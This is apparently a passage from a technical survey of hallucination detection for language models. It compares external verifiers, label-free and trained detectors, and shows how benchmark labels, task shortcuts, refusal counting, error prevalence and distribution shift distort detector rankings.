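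These scores should be read with some caution, partly because the verifiers were not all judging the same claims. Each verifier splits the answer in its own way, and Zheng and colleagues scored only the claims that closely matched one on their reference list. FActScore's claims matched especially poorly on the second dataset. Another reason for caution is that SAFE and FIRE have nearly identical results on the first dataset, which is surprising because they search so differently.

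EAVer had the highest macro-F1 on both datasets. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, accepted about 90% of unsupported claims when used alone, so training and search together made a large difference. But EAVer's training examples came from labeled claims, so it is a trained detector as well as an external verifier.

### When evidence makes a judge worse

Poor evidence can be worse than no evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with different evidence. The claims came from people rather than language models. Of these, 63 were from AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that professional fact-checkers had checked, and 55 were climate claims from social media.

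| Evidence | Accuracy, AVeriTeC | Accuracy, climate claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 69% |
| Passages found by word matching | 38% | 60% |
| Passages chosen by human annotators | 87% | 71% |

The word-matching search often returned irrelevant passages. The model could answer that it had too little evidence, and these passages probably led it to do so even when it could have judged the claim from memory. A second round of searching raised accuracy to 48% on AVeriTeC but lowered it to 56% on the climate claims.

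Even with human-chosen evidence, the model judged only four more of 63 claims correctly on AVeriTeC, and one more of 55 on climate, than it did with no evidence. The model may have seen some of the fact-checkers' published verdicts during training, which would make its memory look more reliable than it would be for new claims.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) also found retrieval unhelpful. On 600 answers from four small models, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.69 and self-consistency 0.64, while retrieval-based verification did worse than guessing. This is weak evidence against retrieval in general, because three of the six methods, including semantic entropy, gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. That suggests a problem with the set-up or the labels.

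Label-free detectors have a different weakness in long answers, where one invention often leads to another. After inventing a university for someone, a model may confidently invent a degree to go with it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used web search to find unsupported claims in answers by four small Qwen3 models, then measured each claim's semantic entropy. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. These follow-on claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones.

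An external verifier could check the degree without relying on the model's confidence in it. However, Chakrabarti used web search as the answer key, so the study does not show how accurate such a verifier would be.

### What verification costs

Checking an article can cost much more than writing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimated the cost of fact-checking articles written by language models. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, but checking it cost more than 20 cents. Web searches made up about two thirds of checking costs on average.

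SAFE can need 13 calls to check one claim: two to prepare it, five to write queries, five to search and one to decide. *VEX-Bench* assumes a price of 2.5 cents per search. At that price, SAFE's 107 searches per answer would cost about $2.70, and EAVer's three would cost about 8 cents. Search prices vary widely, though. Fan and colleagues used a cheaper service and spent about 11 cents on searches for ten answers. For comparison, Min and colleagues paid human annotators about $4 per biography in 2023.

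Developers can also save money on the judging step by using small models. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses a small NLI model to accept claims when it is more than 99% confident that the evidence supports them, and sends only the rest to a large language model. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a checker with 435 million parameters, which needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. Neither approach reduces the cost of searching the web.

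Simple software may be enough to check citations. *HALLMARK* found that rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per citation, while a single call to a language model cost a few cents. Agents that could look things up cost two to five times more than a single call, without a matching gain in accuracy.

Another way to save money is to search only for claims the model is unsure about. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) chooses how to verify each claim from the model's certainty and the consistency of its reasoning. EAVer uses a simpler confidence rating. When Zheng and colleagues removed that rule, searches per answer rose from 4.1 to 7.7 and macro-F1 fell slightly.

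This approach can leave confident errors unchecked. EAVer's verdicts were right for only 85% of the claims it rated high-confidence, 80% of low-confidence claims, and 67% of medium-confidence ones. The medium-confidence claims often concerned familiar subjects with confusing details. For example, Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so pages about it mention both years.

### Missing, outdated and mistaken evidence

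In *FActScore*, Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their best verifier and traced most of them to retrieval. In 70% of the mistakes, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In another 17%, irrelevant passages led to the wrong verdict. Only one of the 30 was a wrong verdict based on the right passage alone.

According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), the standard fact-checking benchmarks provide clean and complete evidence. A verifier may therefore score well on them and still fail when its search returns only some of the relevant evidence.

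Missing evidence is also hard to interpret. One AI-written biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye. Neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other, so the claim counted as unsupported. The missing mention is a reasonable basis for doubting a starring role, but a weaker one for doubting a small part. In *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, 43% of the subjects had no Wikipedia page. It therefore separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims with no evidence. A developer can send the claims with no evidence to a person instead of calling them false.

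Evidence can also be out of date. FActScore used a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023, so it would find no support for a true claim about an event in 2024.

Outside sources are sometimes wrong. Wikipedia said the film *Kick* had won its director "various" debut awards, but its own table listed only one. A web search about a popular myth may return many pages that repeat it. If the model learned the myth from the same pages, the verifier will accept the model's mistake. Consulting more sources helps only if they were not copied from each other.

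Splitting an answer into claims creates other errors. Belikova and Rykov point out that the number of claims the verifier produces affects the final score. If an answer's only error is a wrong date, half of its claims are false when the verifier splits it into two, but only a sixth are false when it splits it into six. Splitting can also hide a false implication. "The minister met the builder in May" and "the builder won the contract in June" may both be true, but together they suggest a bribe that never happened.

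Some questions have no published evidence to check against, such as what happened in a private meeting or whether an unpublished experiment worked. A label-free detector can still score answers to these questions.

### Tests and proofs

Some answers, such as code, can be checked without documents. A developer can run the program on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. Suppose a model writes a function that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year. The function passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but fails for 1900, which was not a leap year. If the test is correct, that failure proves the code is wrong, however confident the model was. The three passes show only that the function works for those years.

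A simpler check is whether the functions a program uses exist. Fan and colleagues flagged code that installed invented packages or called invented functions, such as "read_jsonl" in the data library pandas. This finds made-up names without running tests, but it can't show that the program does what the user wanted.

A proof checker such as Lean can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language by checking that every step follows from axioms, definitions and previously checked results. It does not use confidence estimates or published sources, so it avoids the retrieval errors that limit FActScore.

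The remaining risk is mostly in the translation from ordinary language. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original question. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0, and someone who overlooks this can end up with a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

A rejected proof also doesn't show that the theorem is false, because the proof may have only a small gap that the model could repair. To show that a claim about all numbers is false, a verifier needs a counterexample or a proof of the claim's negation. A detector that labels a theorem false whenever its proof is rejected would therefore flag many true theorems.

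## How are detectors compared, and what distorts the comparison?

A detector that flags every theorem whose proof fails will look accurate on a benchmark that labels proofs as valid or invalid, but much less accurate on one that labels theorems as true or false. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat a score as a measure of the detector and the benchmark together. They sort benchmarks by how the errors arose, which kinds of error count, and what unit of text is labeled.

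### Natural and planted errors

Some benchmarks, such as RAGTruth, collect answers that models wrote for ordinary tasks and have people label the errors. These errors resemble the ones a developer will meet, but their number varies a lot between models and tasks. Other benchmarks provoke errors, as PsiloQA does by withholding the passage a model needs to answer the question. The model still makes these errors itself, but too many of them have the same cause.

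Researchers can also plant errors by writing or generating false answers, as in HaluEval. This lets them control the number and type of errors, but it can leave clues that real errors lack. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested HaluEval, among other datasets, with both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. Their word-overlap measure reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with 0.77 on HaluBench. DRIFT reached 0.96 on HaluEval, but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Some of that drop may be because the model's own errors were harder to detect than the planted ones.

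The planted errors also distorted the ranking. On HaluEval, SAPLMA scored only 0.54, far below DRIFT, although the two probes practically tied on HaluBench.

### Which errors count, and in what unit

Which kind of detector ranks first can depend solely on whether the benchmark measures factuality or faithfulness. If a model adds a true fact from memory to a summary, a label-free detector will probably pass it, while a verifier that compares the summary with its source will flag it.

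Using a narrower definition of hallucination can also change how detectors rank. *HALLMARK* includes 14 types of faulty citation, and in four of them the cited work is real but some details are wrong, such as the conference. Counting flags on those four types as false accusations moved *HALLMARK*'s own rule-based tool ahead of a system that passes the tool's undecided cases to a language model. Conferences have not agreed on which definition to use.

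Detectors can be scored on whole answers, claims or spans (marked stretches of text), and the choice affects the score. If an annotator marks "March 1931" as an error and a detector marks only "1931", the detector has found four of the ten characters and marked nothing else, so its F1 is 0.57. Counted in words, its F1 is 0.67. The detector scores 1 if the benchmark only records which sentences contain errors, and 0 if it requires identical boundaries. Belikova and Rykov give a similar example in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric used with each.

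People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. In Mu-SHROOM, where several annotators marked the same outputs, 22% of the pairs of annotations that differed did so only because one person had marked narrower parts of the same stretches. Belikova and Rykov propose a metric that gives full credit to any marking inside the annotated span. A detector that marks a single character in every error gets a perfect score on this metric while covering only 3% of the erroneous text, so they recommend reporting it alongside a metric that measures overlap.

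### How labelling rules favour some detectors

For question answering, the easiest way to label answers is to compare their words with an answer key. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It computes an F1 score from the fraction of each text that this series makes up. Researchers often label an answer as a hallucination if it scores below a threshold such as 0.3.

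If the key is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because only one of its six words matches, so the rule labels it a hallucination. If the key is "1 October 1998", the answer "1 October 1997" scores 0.67 and counts as correct.

Other labelling methods use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a language-model judge, or people. A judge given the answer key only has to decide whether the model's answer matches it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven labelling rules with human judgements of 450 answers. Language-model judges and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether texts agree, matched the human judgements best. Most rules based on word overlap did poorly, partly because the best threshold depended on the task and on how wordy the answers were.

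Labelling mistakes do not always make a comparison unfair. Suppose a fraction a of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, and a fraction b of those labelled wrong are really correct. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

When a and b are both 0.1, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both detectors look worse than they are, but their ranking is unchanged.

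Santilli and colleagues proved that the ranking of detectors can change when errors in the correctness labels are related to the detectors' scores. Their main example is answer length. A detector based on an answer's total probability scores long answers as more likely to be wrong. ROUGE-L also tends to mark long answers as wrong, even when they are correct, so its labeling errors inflate the detector's measured performance. Two baselines that measured only answer length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap, but came last when the labels came from language-model judges.

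Trained detectors can also learn the rule's mistakes from their training labels, just as Obeso and colleagues' probes may have learned to flag obscure names. Language-model judges reduce the length problem, but Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as judge and detector, since it could make the same mistake in both roles.

### Scores after replacing the labels

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much word-overlap labels had affected earlier results. They scored six label-free detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of questions, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the detectors. One of them, eRank, measures how many independent directions the hidden states vary in.

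| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

With ROUGE-L labels, eRank came first on Llama and EigenScore on Mistral. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy came first on both. The largest drop was in perplexity's AUROC, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The paper's title fits the Mistral results better than the Llama results, where perplexity and semantic entropy barely changed and LN-Entropy improved. The gap between the two sets of scores also shrank for most detectors when the prompt included example answers, probably because the models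 then wrote in the same short style as the reference answers.

Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels but only 40% of ROUGE-L's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so ROUGE-L would do better on a random sample.

Answer length still helped predict which answers were wrong when the judge's labels were used. When the prompt included examples, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy (0.732) and well above perplexity (0.635). Wrong answers in these datasets tended to be longer, so if a complex detector does no better than a word count, there is no evidence that it measures anything beyond length.

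Researchers must also decide how to count refusals. Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, Li and colleagues left them out, and *CHORD* (2026) counts them as correct. This decision can matter more than the choice of detector. Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals, and a consistency detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on the 80 answers. The model refuses the same questions every time, so the detector gives refusals the lowest hallucination scores. Its AUROC is 0.80 if refusals are left out, 0.85 if they count as correct, and 0.40 if they count as hallucinations.

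### The shortcut in RAGTruth

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) found that even on RAGTruth, which has careful human labels, a detector could score well by recognising the type of task.

The dataset combines three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and describing a business from data in JSON, a code-like format. Models hallucinate far more often on the business descriptions. For Llama-2-7B, the study's results imply that 123 of the 150 descriptions in the test set contained hallucinations, compared with 52 of 150 answers and 51 of 150 summaries.

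A rule that flags every business description and nothing else catches 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct responses (12%), which gives an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, which measures how much the model draws on the supplied text and how much on its own memory, was then the leading detector on RAGTruth and reached 0.73. A simple probe could also detect from Llama's hidden states whether the prompt contained JSON, with an AUROC of 1.0, so detectors that read hidden states could easily use the same shortcut.

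Scoring each task separately removes the shortcut. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-7B. The last column shows results for detectors fitted to RAGTruth and tested on the model's answers to SQuAD questions.

| Detector | All of RAGTruth | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-type rule | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
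| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Logistic probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

ReDeEP can score 0.73 overall despite scoring lower on each individual task because AUROC compares every hallucination with every correct response. In this test set, about three quarters of those pairs combine responses from two different tasks, so information about the task helps rank them. On pairs from the same task, ReDeEP's AUROC averages about 0.55. It did somewhat better on Llama-2-13B, but its overall score there (0.82) was also far above its scores on the separate tasks (0.53 to 0.67).

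The logistic probe kept some of its accuracy within each task, so the hidden states may contain a weak signal of hallucination. But Dubanowska and colleagues report the result from the probe's best layer, which probably overstates its accuracy.

On SQuAD, every method performed close to chance, including a fifth that uses features extracted from the hidden states (0.48). The JSON shortcut cannot fully explain this, because the logistic probe also scored 0.51 on SQuAD when trained only on RAGTruth's question answering. The labels may have contributed, since people labelled RAGTruth and a language model labelled the SQuAD answers. The researchers say their results do not prove that a detector based on hidden states can never generalise.

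Li and colleagues report a single RAGTruth score for each detector and model. If their sample combines the three tasks, the shortcut could explain part of SAPLMA's good results on RAGTruth.

### Unequal conditions

Even when the labels are right, a comparison can favour label-free detectors if many of them are run and the one that does best on the test set is reported. Suppose ten detectors all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.04, as it might with 100 wrong and 100 right answers. If those chance effects are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.76 on average, and the best of five about 0.75. The real inflation is smaller, because chance tends to move the scores of detectors tested on the same answers in the same direction.

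In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), the best detector depended on the model tested. On 200 trivia questions, a simple measure of word overlap between samples scored highest for Llama-3.2-3B (0.836) and semantic entropy scored lowest (0.691). For Qwen2.5-3B, semantic entropy scored highest (0.892). But the models answered only 12 and 5 questions correctly, respectively, and the 95% confidence intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, so choosing a detector from either ranking would be mostly luck.

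A developer can avoid this by choosing the detector on separate validation data, but that requires labelled answers even if the detector itself needs none. Tuning a detector's settings can also require labels. ReDeEP trains no classifier, but researchers tune its settings on labelled data. On the Dolly dataset, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned for another dataset, RAGTruth.

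Rankings can also depend on how much labelled data and how many samples each method gets. In *OpenHalDet*, trained detectors learn from 60% of each dataset, while consistency methods get five samples, fewer than their inventors used. A developer with 50 labelled answers and plenty of computing time might therefore get a different ranking. *OpenHalDet* also uses a single random split of each dataset, so its scores don't show how much the results depend on which answers are in the test set.

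For verifiers, the budget is mainly the number of searches. In *HALLMARK*, allowing GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per citation raised the share of faulty citations it caught from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the share of valid citations it wrongly flagged from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it. Verifiers that run on commercial models can also change without notice. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on the same test rose from 7% to 15%.

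Some detectors decline to give a verdict in some cases, and leaving those cases out can make the detectors look much better. The rule-based citation tool in *HALLMARK* reached a verdict on 86% of entries and caught 99% of the faulty citations among them. Counting its undecided cases as valid lowers the catch rate to 82%. Its false-alarm rate was between 5% and 6% either way.

### What AUROC leaves out

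Two detectors can have the same AUROC and perform very differently in practice. Suppose detector A scores half of all hallucinations above every correct answer but can't distinguish the other half from correct answers. Detector B scores half of all correct answers below every hallucination but can't distinguish the other half from hallucinations. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If a hospital can accept false alarms on only 5% of correct answers, A catches 52.5% of hallucinations and B catches 10%.

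AUROC also ignores how common hallucinations are. Suppose 5% of answers are hallucinations, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of correct answers. Among 1,000 answers, it raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are right. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

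Here π is the share of answers that are hallucinations, TPR is the share of hallucinations the detector catches, and FPR is the share of correct answers it flags. On a benchmark where half the answers are hallucinations, 89% of the same detector's alarms are correct. If only 1% of answers are hallucinations, 7.5% of its alarms are correct.

Many benchmarks contain far more errors than ordinary use does, which makes detectors' flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. In *HALLMARK*'s main test set, 54% of the citations are faulty, and about 71% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct when it works without lookups. If only 2% of citations were faulty, a more realistic rate, just 4% of its flags would be correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of correct flags falls from about 92% to 16%. Gemini misses more than half of the faulty citations, but a conference with few reviewers might still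 prefer it because it raises far fewer false alarms.

Precision falls as errors become rarer, but reducing false alarms can offset the drop. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a fraud detector that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. When attacks fall from 1% of interactions to 0.1%, its precision drops from 47.6% to 8.3%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% then brings precision back to 47.4%. Developers seldom know the true rate of errors in advance, so the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates.

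### What a fair comparison must report

A comparison of trained, verifier-based and label-free detectors should state:

- how the errors arose, whether they are errors of fact or of faithfulness, and what unit of text the score covers
- who or what labelled the answers, how well those labels match human judgement, and how refusals were counted
- how many labelled answers each detector used, including any used to choose its settings, its threshold or the detector itself
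- how many samples, searches and seconds each detector needed per answer, and which evidence and model version each verifier used
- separate scores for each task, next to simple baselines such as answer length and task type
- results on a dataset that played no part in training or tuning
- the share of hallucinations caught at a low false-alarm rate, the share of answers that got a verdict, and precision at several realistic error rates, all with confidence intervals

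## Do trained detectors still work on new tasks, subjects and models?

Earlier tests give conflicting results on whether trained detectors work on data unlike their training data. Dubanowska and colleagues' detectors did no better than guessing on a new question set, while Obeso and colleagues' entity probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on text from other models. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 earlier papers that tested probes on unfamiliar data. No two used the same combination of datasets, and seven reported that their own method beat everything they compared it with.

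### Five sources of training data

To put probes on an equal footing, Stacey and colleagues built a testing framework called ProbeDrift and used it to train more than 2,000 of them, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main tests, every probe learned from 1,800 answers, and only the source of those answers changed. For a probe that would face SciQ's science questions, the sources were:

- SciQ itself
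- a mixture of nine other datasets, some with questions and some with texts to summarise
- one other question set, MedQUAD, which covers medicine
- three sets of summaries
- one set of summaries, SamSum, which condenses chat conversations

Three of the six test sets have short answers, averaging two words, and three have long ones, averaging 37. The summarisation test sets swap the roles of questions and summaries. The labels come from AlignScore, the model that checks whether two texts agree. The table gives PRRs (0 is chance, 1 is a perfect ordering) for Llama. The probe is SAPLMA applied to the middle layer. Sequence probability is the total probability of the answer and requires no training.

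| Training data | Probe, short answers | Sequence probability, short | Probe, long answers | Sequence probability, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Mixture of nine others | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

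On short answers, the probe led only when its training data came from the same dataset as the test. On Gemma it trailed even then, with 0.58 against 0.64. A probe trained on medical questions did worse than one trained on summaries, so performance doesn't decline smoothly as the training task becomes less similar to the test task. MedQUAD and SciQ count as the same task because both consist of questions and answers, but they differ greatly in subject and style.

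Each figure in the table comes from a single training run and may be slightly too high by chance. When the researchers repeated the training five times for three of the test sets, the average PRR after training on several datasets from a different task was 0.22, compared with 0.30 in the single run.

Stacey and colleagues write that HUQ-SATMD was the only probing method to beat sequence probability on unfamiliar data. This is true of short answers. HUQ-SATMD scored 0.59 after training on the mixture, and sequence probability is one of its two components. On long answers, many probes beat sequence probability, but only because sequence probability did no better than chance. Length and wording lower an answer's total probability whatever its content, and they matter far more over 37 words than over two. Other label-free methods did little better on long answers. Of the nine tested on Llama,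 the best averaged 0.10, and semantic entropy scored 0.04.

### When the labels decide the result

The results for long answers also depend heavily on which model labels them. When GPT-5 judged the answers instead of AlignScore, the same probes scored between 0.08 and 0.14 on unfamiliar data, rather than between 0.03 and 0.12. The difference was much larger when the probes were also trained on GPT-5's labels. On PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions, probes trained on GPT-5's labels scored 0.69 after training on the same dataset, 0.31 after training on the mixture and 0.46 after training on summaries. Tested against AlignScore's labels, the same probes scored −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13.

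The two rules therefore seem to measure quite different things on this dataset. This may be partly because Llama sometimes answered PubmedQA's questions with only "yes" or "no", and AlignScore gave these answers low scores. A probe trained on AlignScore's labels could partly be learning to detect short answers.

Probes also scored higher on short answers under GPT-5's labels. Under them, the middle-layer probe scored 0.55 after training on the mixture and 0.48 after training on several datasets from a different task. Sequence probability beat this probe on all unfamiliar data under AlignScore, ROUGE-L and exact matching. The researchers don't report its score under GPT-5's labels, so it isn't clear whether it would still lead.

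### Why a probe fails on new data

Stacey and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on a new task, the hidden states still contain information about correctness, but the relation between the hidden states and correctness has changed. Their evidence is that simple linear probes still did well when trained and tested on each dataset separately.

To see how this could happen, suppose hidden states had only two numbers. On trivia, the first number is high for wrong answers, and the second is the same for right and wrong ones. On summaries, the two numbers swap roles. A probe trained on trivia gives all its weight to the first number, so it is useless on summaries, even though a probe trained on summaries would do well.

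To look for such changes, the researchers compressed the hidden states into two numbers chosen to predict correctness on the training data. When they trained on summaries, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the training labels, but only 0.25 with the labels on SciQ and −0.09 on PubmedQA. Training on each dataset's own answers raised the correlation on new answers to 0.52 for SciQ and 0.35 for PubmedQA. These results fit their account but don't show what changed, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a new task usually also brings a different subject, answer length and level of difficulty.

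If this account is right, more labels from the old task should help only a little. Doubling the training data lowered the probe's PRR on a different task from 0.30 to 0.17, while quadrupling it gave a PRR of 0.32, so the effect of extra data was small compared with the noise.

### Layers, tokens and a fallback

Some design choices that hardly mattered on familiar data made a large difference on a different task. Averaged over six models, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.59 on familiar data, and a probe on the last layer scored 0.55. On a different task, they scored 0.20 and 0.05. Averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens, instead of using only the last token's, raised the score from 0.57 to 0.59 on familiar data and from 0.08 to 0.20 on a different task. More elaborate probe designs did not consistently improve the scores.

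A developer could avoid choosing a layer by using all of them. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues treat the hidden states from successive layers as a sequence and feed them to a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, which learns which layers to draw on. Across 20 pairs of training and test sets, their method, CLAP, improved AUROC by 1% to 6% compared with a probe on the last layer. Compared with a probe on the single layer that did best on familiar data, its AUROC ranged from 1.6% lower to 3.6% higher.

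These are percentages of a score that can be very low. Suresh and colleagues give AUROCs for two transfers, both from general questions to questions about which country a city is in. CLAP scored 0.82 and 0.87 on the two original datasets, but only 0.57 and 0.56 on the city questions. These figures do not support the abstract's description of CLAP as highly reliable on unfamiliar data.

Another option is to rely on the probe only for answers that resemble its training data. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each answer's hidden states lie from those of the training answers. For the closest answers, their method weights the probe and sequence probability equally. The weight on sequence probability rises with distance, and the method uses sequence probability alone for any answer that lies farther out than half of the training answers.

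On short answers from Llama, this fallback scored 0.66 with familiar training data and 0.61 with the mixture, higher than either the probe or sequence probability alone. In the other three conditions it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, so the probe in effect contributed nothing. On long answers the fallback made results worse because it relied on a signal that was no better than chance. Even with familiar training data it scored 0.20, against 0.32 for the probe alone. It also ranks answers against the rest of the test set, so a developer would have to adapt it to score answers one at a time.

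### Training on scores instead of hidden states

A trained detector can also learn from the scores of other detectors. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) gave four kinds of classifier up to 17 confidence and consistency scores for each answer, including semantic entropy, P(True) and several measures based on token probabilities. The simplest classifier uses the same logistic formula as a probe, but with 17 weights instead of thousands, so it needs fewer labels. They tested the classifiers on two Gemini and two GPT models, using questions, code and claims from long answers.

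The best classifier beat the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. Simple classifiers often reached their full accuracy with 100 to 200 labelled answers. Pawar and colleagues' classifiers, which learned from fewer kinds of score, had a less clear advantage on GPT-5.4.

Many of the gains are small. On code, AUROC rose by 0.01 or 0.02. In the 20 comparisons on short answers, the median gain was about 0.03 and the largest was 0.07. Seven of the 20 changes were below 0.02, including two slight losses. Some of the smallest gains may be noise. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the results list the best text-only score as 0.828 but the best score of any kind as 0.818, which shouldn't be possible if both come from the same answers.

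Chauhan and colleagues used the test answers to choose the best single score, which a developer couldn't do, so they argue that the classifiers' true gains should be at least as large as reported. But they apparently also used the test answers to choose which of the four classifiers to report, which favours the classifiers. Choosing among 17 scores probably inflates the result more than choosing among four closely related classifiers, so their argument is reasonable, but the two effects partly cancel out.

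They then trained each classifier on one dataset and tested it on a companion dataset. The pairs were two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of factual questions, two kinds of programming problem, and claims about rivers paired with claims about mushrooms. The classifier beat the best single score in 23 of 28 transfers, tied in two and lost in three. Moving to the companion dataset never lowered AUROC by more than 0.03.

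### Do scores transfer better than hidden states?

Those 23 wins and the failures in ProbeDrift came from tests of very different changes, so comparing them doesn't show that classifiers should learn from scores. Chauhan and colleagues kept the subject or the type of problem the same, and did not test a move from mathematics to trivia or from one model to another. Every change tested in ProbeDrift was larger than a move between two sets of mathematics problems.

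Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, used linear probes throughout to test both mild and larger changes. They trained the probes on 19 different inputs and seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-8B.

| Input to the probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
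| Share of attention paid to the prompt | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Highest token probability | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Token entropy | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Probes on hidden states did well on new datasets in the same format, so the good results between companion datasets don't show that scores transfer better. When the format changed, these probes lost much of their accuracy, but probes trained on token probabilities alone did no better.

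The token entropy result is surprising because a score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. A linear probe with a single number as input can learn little more than whether a high value means "right" or "wrong". If the opposite is true in the new dataset, the whole ranking is reversed. Srey and colleagues saw such reversals with two other single-number inputs, and the same probably happened with entropy. A label-free detector avoids this problem because its designer decides in advance what a high value means.

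In ProbeDrift, a trained detector similarly did much worse with unfamiliar training data, even though one of its inputs was robust. The detector, SATRMD-MSP, learns from sequence probability and measures of how unusual the hidden states are. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.60 with familiar training data but between 0.05 and 0.30 otherwise, while sequence probability alone stayed at 0.57.

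None of these tests covers a classifier that learns from agreement between repeated answers. Such agreement seems to account for much of the success of Chauhan and colleagues, whose classifiers beat the best single input in 19 of 20 cases when they used only scores based on the text, and in 11 of 20 when they used only token probabilities from one answer. A classifier that learns from agreement might transfer well, because disagreement between answers may mean much the same thing in mathematics as in trivia. Testing this would require training the classifier on one task and applying it to another, using tasks as different as those in ProbeDrift.

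Internal Variance was the most stable input in the table. Its three numbers are token entropy and two measures of how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer. Condensing thousands of numbers to three discards detail that helps on familiar data, but also makes the probe less able to learn the quirks of one dataset. The advantage may not carry over to other models, because the ranking of the inputs changed considerably when the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 3.

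### Scoring a whole conversation

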